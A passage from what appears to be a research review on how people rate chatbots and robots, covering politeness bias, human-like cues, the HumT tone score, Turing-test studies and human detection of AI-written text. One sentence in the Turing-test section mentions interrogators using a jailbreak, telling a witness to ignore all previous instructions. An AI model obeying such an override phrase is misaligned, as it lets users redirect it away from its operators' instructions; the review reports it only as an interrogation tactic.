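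Most of these experiments compare one machine with another, so they can't show how much politer people would have been to a person. *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) made that comparison for conversation, though not for ratings. In the experiment, 130 students discussed by text which items would help them survive in a desert. Some believed their partner was a computer program and others believed it was a student next door, but all received replies from the same scripted table. Those who believed their partner was human wrote longer comments, averaging 34.9 words against 27.9. They also made over four times as many remarks about the relationship (11.9 against 2.8), such as compliments, agreement, personal disclosures and the occasional insult. People did treat the program socially, but much less than they did a partner they believed was human.

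### Reviews collected by a chatbot

In all of these experiments, people judged the machine itself. Companies also use chatbots to collect opinions about other things, such as a refrigerator or a meal. Under the rule about telephone calls, people should answer these questions honestly, because they aren't rating the chatbot. Research on reviews suggests that they give kinder answers anyway.

Dimitrios Tsekouras, Dominik Gutt and Irina Heimbach published the main study, *The robo bias in conversational reviews*, in 2024. Rotterdam School of Management (2024), where two of them work, describes the design. In online experiments, people watched a short film and reviewed it through a conventional form, a moderately human-like chatbot or a very human-like one. In a field experiment, students evaluated a university course through either a chatbot or a form. People gave higher ratings through the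 chatbots than through the forms, and higher still through the very human-like one. The reviews they gave to chatbots were also shorter and less helpful to readers.

*Retailers, Reviews, and… Robots?* (Heimbach, 2024) suggests two ways a human-like chatbot could raise the ratings it collects. People enjoy chatting with a moderately human-like chatbot, and some of that enjoyment carries over into the rating. A very human-like chatbot also makes people feel that somebody is there, which the paper compares to the discomfort of giving bad feedback face to face. Only the second process resembles politeness, since any pleasant way of answering, including a well-designed form, could produce the first.

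Neither university's summary gives the size of the increase, so it is hard to say how much a retailer's star ratings would change. The team's earlier work offers some support for the direction of the effect. In *The Rise of Robo-Reviews*, Goeken, Tsekouras and colleagues (2020) ran an online field experiment with 438 people and found that a chatbot raised ratings most when the product or service was objectively poor. They attribute this to audience tuning, or adjusting an opinion to suit the listener. Only a dissatisfied customer has to choose between being honest and keeping the exchange pleasant, which may also be why the pleasant chat with Pepper revealed so little.

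In a longer working paper of the same name, Tsekouras, Gutt and Heimbach (2020) combined four studies with 1,012 respondents. Ratings collected by the chatbot stayed higher even after they accounted for whether the seller or a third party was asking for the review. If people were only sparing the feelings of whoever had a stake in the answer, they should have given franker reviews to a third party's chatbot. The conversation itself seems to matter, but a chatbot differs from a form in many ways, such as pace, effort and layout, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of the conversation matters.

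Surveys about people's own lives give more mixed results. Respondents may try to make themselves look good, which is a different bias from flattering the interviewer, though a sense of company could cause both. Tourangeau (2001) described the concern that even a slightly human-like interface might have this effect. He and his colleagues added pictures and voices to web and telephone surveys in three studies, each with more than 1,000 people, and found only one significant effect, which was very small. In a later experiment summarised in the review *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a humanised survey chatbot produced more socially desirable answers than a plain one. Respondents also enjoyed it more and told it more about themselves. A chatbot that replies to what people say may create a stronger sense of company than a photograph beside a questionnaire,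 but one experiment is not enough to establish this.

### Ratings inside a chat window

No one appears to have published the obvious test with a current language model, which is to have people talk to a chatbot and then randomly assign them to rate it when the same chatbot asks, when a different one asks, or on a plain form. Today's chatbots have several of the triggers on Nass's list, so his theory predicts clearly higher ratings when the chatbot asks about itself. Heyselaar expects people to stop treating chatbots as social actors once the novelty is gone, so on her account any such effect should shrink as chatbots become ordinary.

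In the closest recent work, *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models via LLM-Powered In-the-Moment User Experience* (2025), a language model interviewed people about a chatbot they had just used. When the interviewer asked for a score, many people gave a perfect 5. A program also estimated scores from their interview comments, and these varied more, with a significant fraction of 1s and 2s. People may have been lenient when they had to name a number, or the program may have given too much weight to small complaints. Since the same interviewer collected both the scores and the comments, the gap can't show whether people would have scored the chatbot lower if a different interviewer had asked.

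*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) asked respondents to rate the AI interviewer, which they knew was artificial. They rated it above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, motivating, clear and impartial, and above it by less for compassion. Before the study began, the researchers had defined success as an average above the midpoint. That criterion is easy to meet if people tend to be generous to an interviewer they have just talked to, and the result includes no comparison that would show whether these respondents were.

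For now, evaluators have to extrapolate from studies of the older machines and the review chatbots. These studies apply most directly to a chatbot that types "Was this helpful?" as part of the conversation. A thumbs-up button beside the reply works more like a form and may not feel like a question from the chatbot.

The bias does more harm when it varies between systems. Suppose one chatbot deserves an 8 and another a 5, and each asks for its own rating. If politeness adds half a point to both, they score 8.5 and 5.5, still three points apart. If people are kinder to the worse one, as Goeken and colleagues found with poor products, politeness might add 0.2 to the better chatbot's score and 0.8 to the worse one's. They would then score 8.2 and 5.8, only 2.4 points apart. A very human-like chatbot may also gain more than a plain one and so outscore a slightly better system.

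If Nass's team was right that people tell white lies when a computer asks them to rate it, politeness also makes their ratings more alike. Raters would then agree more as their ratings became less valid.

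## Does a more human-like manner raise or lower ratings of the same content?

Politeness matters mainly when the machine itself collects the rating. A name, a voice or a chatty tone could affect ratings even on an anonymous form, because raters encounter these cues while using the system. Measuring that effect requires randomly assigning people to receive the same content in different manners. The experiments closest to this design have had mixed results.

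### A car called Iris

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) reported on 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, while an experimenter followed a script explaining the car's features and what was about to happen. The third had the same self-driving car, but it had a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that followed nearly the same script. Everyone drove two courses of about six minutes each and filled in a questionnaire after the first. Near the end of the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit all but one of the drivers.

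The researchers took calmness in the crash as a sign of trust. They measured how much each driver's heart rate rose, and 42 students watched the videos and rated how startled the drivers looked. On these measures combined, Iris's drivers were 0.68 standard deviations calmer than those in the nameless self-driving car. On the questionnaire, however, drivers did not report liking or trusting Iris significantly more. Iris's lead of 0.48 standard deviations in overall trust, the result that supports the paper's main claim, comes from averaging the questionnaire with the calmness measures.

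The questionnaire result matters most for evaluators, because raters usually give their judgments on forms. Reported trust was somewhat higher for Iris, and with about 33 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. The bodily result is clearer but harder to interpret. A person delivered the script in one group and the car delivered it in the other, so the speaker changed along with the cues. A familiar voice may also calm people whether or not they trust the driving.

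Drivers also blamed Iris and its makers less for the crash, by 0.44 standard deviations. Waytz and colleagues had predicted this because the other driver was clearly at fault, and people tend to excuse a competent person when someone else causes an accident. The researchers did not test a crash that the car caused.

### A chatbot that leaves the problem unsolved

In one experiment from Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues' *Blame the Bot* (2022), 197 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken just before a trip. For some, the story also included a late delivery, time on hold and a series of unhelpful representatives, to make them angry. Everyone then went through a scripted chat with a bot that explained how to return the camera but could not get them a new one in time for the trip, and finally promised a call from a representative.

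The bot was either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a picture and said "I". Participants rated it from one to five stars on overall satisfaction, customer service, problem resolution, speed and helpfulness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. They also ran the experiment separately with a sad story instead of an angry one.

| Mood of the story | Plain bot (stars) | Jamie (stars) | Difference |
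|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 | +0.28, not significant |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 | −0.49 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 | +0.63 |

Jamie offered the same help as the plain bot, so its name, picture and pronoun biased the ratings, lowering them among angry customers and raising them among sad ones. The five ratings also rose and fell almost together, which suggests that people were expressing one general feeling about the chat rather than judging its speed or helpfulness separately.

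The penalty only just reached statistical significance, and even the neutral story was likely to make people angry or frustrated. When 50 other people read the two stories, they rated how angry or frustrated they would expect to feel at 5.5 out of 7 after the neutral one and 6.1 after the angry one. That is a small difference to explain a change from a slight bonus to a half-star penalty.

Crolic and colleagues also looked at 461,689 real chats with a phone company's bot, of which customers had rated 34,639. Every customer saw the same cartoon woman, so the researchers used how often a customer typed her name as a sign of treating her like a person. In chats with angry words, customers who used the name more gave lower ratings, while in chats without anger, use of the name was not significantly related to ratings. The researchers controlled for how well the software understood each message,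 but customers chose when to use the name, and some may have started because the chat was going badly.

Crolic and colleagues attribute the penalty to customers expecting more help from a human-like bot than it can give, and angry customers punishing it when it falls short. Two of the later experiments support this. The penalty disappeared when the bot solved the problem, and also when people expected less of a human-like bot from the start. The results for sad customers are harder to explain, because they should have been just as disappointed. Crolic and colleagues argue that sadness, unlike anger, does not drive people to blame and retaliate. That could explain why sad customers didn't penalize the human-like bot, but hardly why they rated it higher. Perhaps they liked the company, as the three-factor theory would suggest.

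A milder failure brought no penalty. In *Sequential model based on human cognitive processing to robot acceptance* (Saeki and Ueda, 2024), 76 people read stories in Japanese about a robot receptionist that directs a customer to a shop selling leather bags. The robot was pictured as either more or less appealing, its manner was polite or casual, and its directions either worked or went slightly wrong. When the directions worked, people thought the more appealing robots had helped more, although the directions were identical. Politeness had no clear effect on that rating. When the directions went slightly wrong, neither looks nor politeness changed how much people thought the robot had helped, but an appealing look and a polite manner each still made them keener to deal with it again.

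All of these robots had a head, torso, hands and legs, and the pictures were designed to vary in appeal rather than human-likeness. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of pleasant looks than of human-like ones. It does show that a rater can want to meet a robot again without believing it was any more useful.

### Robots that look unlike people

In *Blame the Bot*, customers expected too much of a human-like machine. People may also compare such a machine with themselves and find it inferior. Nazir, Lebrun and Li (2023), in *Improving the acceptability of social robots*, tested this with cartoon robots that had the same face and trunk but different limbs. Some moved in ways a person could copy, by walking on two legs or hopping on one. Others rolled on wheels or floated. Their hands varied similarly, from five fingers to a device that made objects hover. The researchers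 told participants that all the robots were equally fast and equally good at handling objects, so that nobody would rate a hopping robot lower because it seemed slow.

One group judged which robot in each pair looked more human, and another judged which had more of certain human qualities, such as creativity and intelligence. A third group watched clips of a robot approaching some people and predicted whether those people would include, ignore, exclude or attack it. Among robots with human-like movements, the hopper looked less human than the walker and scored lower on human qualities. Among the other robots, those that looked less human scored higher, and the floating robot, which looked least human of all, scored highest. Predictions of how well people would receive the robots followed the same pattern.

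The paper's subtitle, "Make them look different from humans", covers only half of the findings. They also suggest that if a robot has legs, it is better to give it two. The study measured acceptance indirectly, by asking participants to predict what other people would do instead of rating the robots for themselves. The use of cartoons is less of a concern, because a meta-analysis that Nazir and colleagues cite found no difference between pictures of robots and real ones.

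Two designs can also look equally human and still get different ratings. In *Calm beats cute*, Buchem, Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues (2026) showed 126 people a video of Neffy, a small robot that guides breathing exercises, and then pictures of it in four styles. A calm, meditating figure and a cartoon figure seemed about equally human, but people rated the meditating one as more competent and trustworthy and preferred it as a breathing companion. The animal-like version seemed warmest, and the machine-like one came last on every measure. Buchem and colleagues conclude that a design should suit its purpose, and that a calm design suits a breathing exercise. The result concerns first impressions, because participants judged pictures and did not do the exercises with each version.

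### Why human-likeness and approval go together

Most studies of this question ask people how human-like a robot or chatbot seems and how much they approve of it, then correlate the answers, rather than assigning human-like cues at random. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined 108 such samples, with 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, chatbots and similar systems. A correlation of 0 means that two ratings are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Because the studies differed in their robots, tasks and participants, the last column gives the range in which most of the underlying correlations probably lie.

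| Correlated with perceived human-likeness | Average correlation | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | 0.54 | 0.28 to 0.80 |
| Likeability | 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
| Satisfaction | 0.41 | 0.31 to 0.51 |
| Intention to use | 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.48 |
| Usefulness | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.53 |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

Liking is associated with perceived human-likeness much more consistently than trust is. In some settings, people probably trust the more human-like machine less. These outcomes are all opinions, not measures of how well people performed with the machine's help.

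Blut and colleagues also found that the link with intention to use was stronger for female robots than for others (0.52 against 0.31), and weaker when the robot looked after people's possessions, as in cleaning or storage (0.17 against 0.36). Customers see little of a robot that cleans while they are out, so its manner has less chance to influence them. The link was also stronger for systems without a body, including chatbots, than for physical robots, but this difference disappeared when the researchers analysed all the conditions together.

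None of these figures shows that human-like cues bias ratings. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot that gives everyone the same human-like cues. It understands half of them and solves their problems, so they rate it 8 out of 10 for usefulness and 6 for human-likeness. It misunderstands the other half, who rate it 4 and 3. The two ratings are perfectly correlated, but the cues can't have caused the difference because they were the same for everyone; good service made the chatbot seem both more useful and more human.

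Other things can produce the same pattern. Some people give high marks to everything, and better-funded robots may be both more lifelike and more capable. The questions may also overlap. In the car experiment, Waytz and colleagues measured perceived human-likeness partly by asking how smart the car was and how well it could plan a route, which is close to asking whether it drove competently. They found that these answers statistically accounted for the effect of the cues on trust. This finding is also a correlation, even though they assigned the cues at random.

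In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 conversations with language models. They found that warmth and cognitive empathy (an apparent grasp of what someone else thinks and feels) predicted both how human-like a model seemed and how useful people found it. Competence predicted usefulness and trust, but not human-likeness. The link between warmth and usefulness could be a bias, or warmer replies may have answered people's questions better.

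### Measuring human-like tone in text

Large datasets already record which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Scoring how human-like each answer sounds with a program would let researchers check whether people prefer the more human-like ones. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduces such a score, called HumT. It resembles AnthroScore but is applied to the chatbot's own words rather than to people's descriptions of the chatbot.

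HumT relies on GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable a piece of text is. The program places "He said", "She said" and "It said" in front of an answer and compares the results:

HumT = log [ (P("He said" + answer) + P("She said" + answer)) ÷ P("It said" + answer) ]

P is the probability GPT-2 gives to the whole string, averaged over 100 runs. A score above zero means the answer fits a person better than a thing. "Hello!" scores above zero, and computer code scores below it. High-scoring answers use "I" and warm words more often, while low-scoring ones are more analytical. The program uses only the first 300 characters, roughly 50 words, so opening pleasantries strongly affect the score of a long answer.

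To check the score, four students labelled 60 chatbot answers and 60 texts from the web as human-like or not. They agreed well with one another, and the texts they called human-like had significantly higher scores. But the students knew the project and may have shared the researchers' idea of what sounds human. Users may judge differently, since *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, a pilot study of three chatbots, found that an automated measure of human-likeness did not match users' impressions well.

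Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to five collections of human preferences, covering hundreds of thousands of answers. In all five, the preferred answers sounded slightly less human-like on average than the rejected ones. The gap was widest in PRISM, where 1,500 people from 75 countries compared more than 20 models, often on questions about values. Preferred answers there averaged about 0.04 and rejected ones 0.08 (the paper's worked example reverses these figures). Because the score is a logarithm, this means the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like. Greetings were an exception. Preferred answers to them scored about 3% higher, but the difference was not significant. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

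These results contradict a common assumption among designers, but they don't show that raters dislike a human tone, because the two answers in each pair usually came from different models and differed in content. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make code run asynchronously. The rejected answer is "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one begins listing ways to do it, which is more useful regardless of tone. In another example, a chatbot is asked its age, and people preferred the answer that it is an AI to the answer that it is 30.

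Tone and quality can be very hard to separate. Cheng and colleagues examined a set of mathematics problems used to test reward models, which learn to predict people's choices. They found the word "I" in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. A rater who chose answers only for their correctness would therefore appear to dislike the first person.

The researchers also trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to sound less human-like, using 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like answer. On 500 prompts where the new version and the original differed noticeably in tone, paid participants preferred the less human-like answer 40% of the time and the original 36% of the time, a difference that was not significant. Some participants liked the original's friendliness, while others objected to an AI saying it is sorry or found the new version "more to the point".

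Starting from one model removes some of the differences between systems in this comparison, but the retrained model also gave more information in fewer words. To isolate tone, an evaluator has to change much less. Cheng and colleagues cite an example from research on trust in which an answer about the dose of Levaquin, a drug for infections, starts with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". If the rest of the answer is identical, only the opening words can explain a difference in ratings.

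### What raters are asked to judge

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what raters were asked. Saeki and Ueda's participants wanted to meet the polite robot again but did not clearly think it had helped more, and in the meta-analysis human-likeness was more closely associated with liking than with usefulness. In *Calm beats cute*, the warmest design was not the one that seemed most competent. Human-like cues therefore probably affect ratings more when people judge which chatbot is more pleasant to talk to than when they judge which is more useful. Asking about usefulness does not remove the effect, though, because people still rated Jamie differently from the plain bot for the same service.

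The experiments give little support to the idea that the remaining disagreement comes from a difference between appearance and wording. Most of those that favour human-like cues do involve a voice, a face or a body, while HumT measures text. But Jamie's picture and first-person wording raised or lowered ratings depending on the customer's mood. When Saeki and Ueda varied looks and politeness separately, both made people keener to deal with the robot again, and neither changed the effect of the other.

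The kind of task probably matters more. Blut and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people preferred human-like robots for social roles and machine-like ones for investigative jobs such as lab assistant. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in the chat section of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, where the answers marked as correct sound more human-like than the rejected ones. That section makes up a quarter of the total score.

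An evaluation's result can depend on its mix of prompts. Suppose a chatty manner raises a system's ratings by 0.3 points in casual conversation and lowers them by 0.1 on factual questions. If a quarter of the prompts are casual, the two effects cancel, and the evaluator may conclude that manner makes no difference. If half are casual, the chatty system gains 0.1 points even though its answers are no better.

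## Can people tell a chatbot from a person, and what do they go by?

The drivers who heard Iris's voice knew it came from a car, but people reading a message online often have to work out whether a person or a program wrote it. Raters who aren't told the source may do the same, and they may rely on names, pronouns and chatty phrases, which can also change a rating directly.

### The three-party test

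In the standard version of Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, who both try to seem human. The interrogator then decides which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the five-minute limit and 70% success rate people often quote as rules of the game come from a separate prediction Turing made about how machines would perform around the year 2000.

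Some researchers have used a simpler game with a single witness, who may be a person or a machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that interrogators in such a game took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret by themselves, because an interrogator who tends to assume that strangers are human will call many machines human too. This tendency can't help the machine when there are two witnesses, since exactly one of them is a person. Interrogators who can't tell the two apart will pick the machine as the person half the time.

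Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025) reports 1,023 games in which an interrogator questioned two witnesses, one human and one machine. The players were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both chats side by side, sent the first message in each and had up to five minutes. Messages could not exceed 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that speed would not give it away. A typical game lasted about four minutes and contained eight messages.

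All the language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. In some games they also received the persona of a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
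| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA was included to check whether interrogators were just guessing. If they had been, they would have chosen it half the time too, and the results for the other machines would have meant very little.

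Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. If they couldn't tell it from a person, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time, so they evidently noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and that GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than many people did.

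The contest was not quite even, though. The researchers had tested five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the best ones, while nobody told the human witnesses what kind of person to be. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

Five minutes is also rather short, so the researchers repeated the test in 15-minute games with 205 people from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human over the actual person in 89 of 150 games (59%), only just significantly more than half. They picked Llama in 56% of its games and ELIZA in 17%.

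Llama took part in both tests, and its share on Prolific fell from 65% to 56%, which may be a small benefit of the extra ten minutes or may be chance. This is a fairer comparison than GPT-4.5's 76% with GPT-5's 59% on Prolific, where the model changed as well as the time.

### What interrogators asked and what they noticed

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, about things like the witness's job or day, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In only 12% of games did they ask the kind of question Turing had imagined, on subjects such as chess or arithmetic.

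Interrogators were right most often when they typed something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few of them did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models' training data includes a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so models can easily produce more of it.

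The reasons people gave for their verdicts show a similar mismatch. They most often cited the witness's writing style (27% of reasons), such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some had only a feeling they couldn't explain. But the verdicts that were most often correct were based on how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or on a gap in the witness's knowledge. One interrogator identified the human witness because that person didn't know something any AI should know.

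These are correlations, because the interrogators chose their own questions. People who think of typing nonsense may be better at the game in other ways, so teaching others to do it might not help them much.

Similarly, several players voted for ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the 23% this very limited program received. They expected an AI to behave like a modern chatbot, and ELIZA didn't. The result therefore depends on what people expect of machines as well as of other people, and it may change as those expectations do.

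The students were better interrogators than the Prolific participants with nearly every kind of question they asked. They may have benefited from sharing a campus and its slang with the human witness. Knowing the other person well might help even more. To test this, Wellyanto and colleagues built a chatbot from ten years of one researcher's private messages and asked friends and colleagues to tell it apart from the researcher. They chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, this result is consistent with guessing but also with an accuracy of about 80%.

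### Why the results differ so much

In other tests, judges' accuracy has ranged from chance to perfect. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party game in Finnish. They expected Finnish to be harder for a chatbot than English because there is far less Finnish training text and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. Each of the 36 judges put written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. In the end, 47% of the judges were right, 44% were wrong and 8% were too unsure to count either way.

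People did better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, where Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 chatbots into three-minute group chats of four. Everyone then said which of the others were human, and the people were right 72% of the time.

The largest study used finished conversations instead of live ones. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 510 conversations and asked judges whether each speaker was a person or a machine. Judges recognised 66% of the human speakers and 47% of the machines, an average of about 57%. The whole study had 1,916 human judges and covered six tasks, including conversation and captioning pictures. An earlier version by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) describes a live game on a phone app, in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo and identified the person every time.

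| Test | Machine | What the judge did | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, persona | GPT-4.5 | Questioned two witnesses for 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, no persona | GPT-4.5 | Questioned two witnesses for 5 minutes | 64% |
| Jones and Bergen, persona | GPT-5 | Questioned two witnesses for 15 minutes | 41% |
| Finnish test | ChatGPT 5.2 | Questioned two witnesses, no time limit | 47% |
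| Turing Hotel | Small open models | Chatted in a group of four for 3 minutes | 72% |
| Transcripts | Nine models, mostly older | Read a finished conversation | about 57% |
| Phone app | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Questioned two witnesses, up to 20 exchanges | 100% |

Only the prompt's effect is supported by a clean comparison. Jones and Bergen randomly assigned the same model with or without a persona, and accuracy was 64% without it and 27% with it. The Finnish researchers didn't want their own skill at writing prompts to affect the result, so they asked the model to write its own. It wrote instructions to use everyday expressions, leave some sentences incomplete, forget things now and then and avoid constant friendly validation. The researchers added that each answer should be about as long as the human one. The models in the Turing Hotel also had personalities but no limit on message length, and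 their messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, which were about five words.

Asking questions probably also helps, since a judge reading a transcript has only what the speakers happened to discuss. In the phone game, judges could ask about age and family, and GPT-3.5 struggled to give convincing answers. But newer models with a persona have passed as human under live questioning, so being able to ask questions isn't enough on its own.

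More time does not seem to help judges much. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, many times longer than the chats in the Turing Hotel, yet the judges did worse. In the transcripts, too, longer conversations helped only slightly. The machines in the last three rows of the table were older or much smaller than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which may explain more of the spread in results than any feature of the tests.

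The Finnish result is less certain than the word "passed" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Segersven and Henttonen counted the test as passed if accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easy to achieve in a small test. Of the 33 judges who made up their minds, 17 were right. That is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 67%, so Finnish judges might be no better than guessing or fairly good at telling a chatbot from a person.

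### Measuring skill separately from guesswork

The percentages for single speakers also depend on how readily judges answer "human". Zhang and colleagues' judges recognised more people than machines, but this doesn't show that people were easier to recognise, because someone who answers "human" every time will recognise every person and no machines.

Sensitivity (d′), which Looser and Wheatley used with blended faces, separates skill from this kind of leaning. Call it a hit when a judge says "human" of a person, and a false alarm when a judge says "human" of a machine. Then

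d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge with no skill has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and therefore a d′ of 0, however often they answer "human". Zhang and colleagues' judges rated 66% of the people and 53% of the machines as human, so their d′ was about 0.41 − 0.08, or 0.33. That is low compared with the d′ of about 2 for a judge who rates 84% of people and 16% of machines as human.

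In The Turing Hotel, judges labelled 72% of participants correctly, but they would have scored the same by calling everyone a machine. Half of the participants they labelled "human" were machines, so changing all those labels to "machine" would have corrected as many errors as it introduced. Di Maio and colleagues also describe the 72% as the share of cases in which a judge named all the humans in the room and nobody else, but only the first description fits their other figures.

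The judges still showed some skill. They correctly identified 66% of the humans, and the published figures imply that they called only about a quarter of the machines human, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. But because machines outnumbered people, always answering "machine" would also have scored well. Accuracy of 72% in this test therefore can't be compared directly with 72% in a game where half of the witnesses are human.

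### Is the information missing, or do people miss it?

Judges may fail to tell a chatbot's text from a person's because the two are too alike for anyone to distinguish, or because the judges overlook real differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*, with 3,824 human judges.

Zhao and colleagues used Strange Stories, a psychological test in which people read a short tale involving something like a lie or a misunderstanding and explain what a character meant or thought. They collected answers from people and GPT-4, and later from a new group of people and GPT-5. They kept only correct answers so that judges couldn't identify the author by spotting a mistake. Each judge saw a single story with one human and one machine answer. Half the judges were asked to find the human answer and half the machine one, and all of them explained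 their choice afterwards.

The chatbots in this study weren't told to imitate a person. The study is therefore closer to ordinary rating than the Turing tests are, since raters mostly see chatbots that aren't pretending to be anyone.

The researchers divide the problem into three parts. Encoding is how much information the text contains about its author. Readout is how well a judge uses that information. Meta-readout is how well a judge can say afterwards which information they used.

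#### Encoding

To measure encoding, the researchers scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typing errors, punctuation, redundancy and conversational tone. They then trained a simple statistical classifier to identify the human answer in each pair from the differences between the two answers. It was right for 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of those with GPT-5, which wrote more like people did. The classifier identified GPT-4 mostly by the length of its answers. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors.

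#### Readout

People did much worse than the classifier. The table gives d′ with an approximate percentage of correct choices in brackets.

| Judges' task | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Find the machine's answer | 1.36 (75%) | 0.77 (65%) |
| Find the human answer | 1.10 (71%) | 0.27 (55%) |

The percentages depend on how the researchers calculated d′. Zhao and colleagues counted a hit when the judge said "first" and the target was first, and a false alarm when the judge said "first" and the target was second. They then subtracted the z of the false-alarm rate from the z of the hit rate. Many textbooks also divide this difference by √2 when the judge chooses between two texts, because the judge has two texts to go on instead of one. Without that step, the share correct for a judge with no preference for either position is Φ(d′/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position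 on the bell curve back into a proportion. A reader who assumed the textbook version would convert a d′ of 1.36 into 83% instead of 75%. A correction for small samples may make the percentages in the table slightly too low.

With GPT-5's answers, people were right between 55% and 65% of the time, while the classifier sorted the same pairs correctly 92.5% of the time. Most of people's errors therefore come from not using information that is in the text.

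The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the classifier learned from answers labelled by author, while each judge saw one pair and got no feedback. But other evidence also suggests that people make poor use of the cues in the text. Each pair contained one human answer and one machine answer, so identifying either one also identifies the other. Yet with GPT-5, people did about ten percentage points worse when asked which answer was human than when asked which was the machine's. The texts were identical, so the difference must come from how people used them.

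GPT-5 also took the test as a judge, without training on labelled pairs, and reached a d′ of 2.09 and 2.01 on the two tasks. These scores convert to about 85% correct, although the true figure is probably nearer 90%, because the small-sample correction lowers very high scores the most. The AI answers came from GPT-5 itself, which may have made them easier for it to recognise. Not all AI models judge this well. GPT-4 did worse than people, and when it had to find the human answer it was wrong more often than right, because it mistook long answers for human ones. In the Turing Hotel, the small models were also worse than people at picking out the humans.

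To see what people went by, the researchers trained a second set of classifiers to predict the judges' choices from the same 12 features. They then measured how closely the two sets of weights matched, which they called alignment. For example, the text classifier might give punctuation a weight of −3, because dense punctuation points to a machine, and typing errors +4, because they point to a person. A judge who weighs the two features in the same way has an alignment of 1. A judge who relies on both just as heavily but mistakes dense punctuation for a sign of a person has weights of +3 and +4, and an alignment of (−9 + 16) ÷ 25, or 0.28.

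People's alignment was 0.78 with GPT-4 and 0.62 with GPT-5 on one task, and 0.70 and 0.35 on the other. With GPT-5, they still treated long answers as a sign of a machine, even though GPT-5, unlike GPT-4, didn't write longer answers than people did. They also made little use of punctuation and typing errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were applying rules that had worked on older chatbots. But when the task was to find the machine's answer, the people who used chatbots most had stopped relying on length and used punctuation and typing errors correctly.

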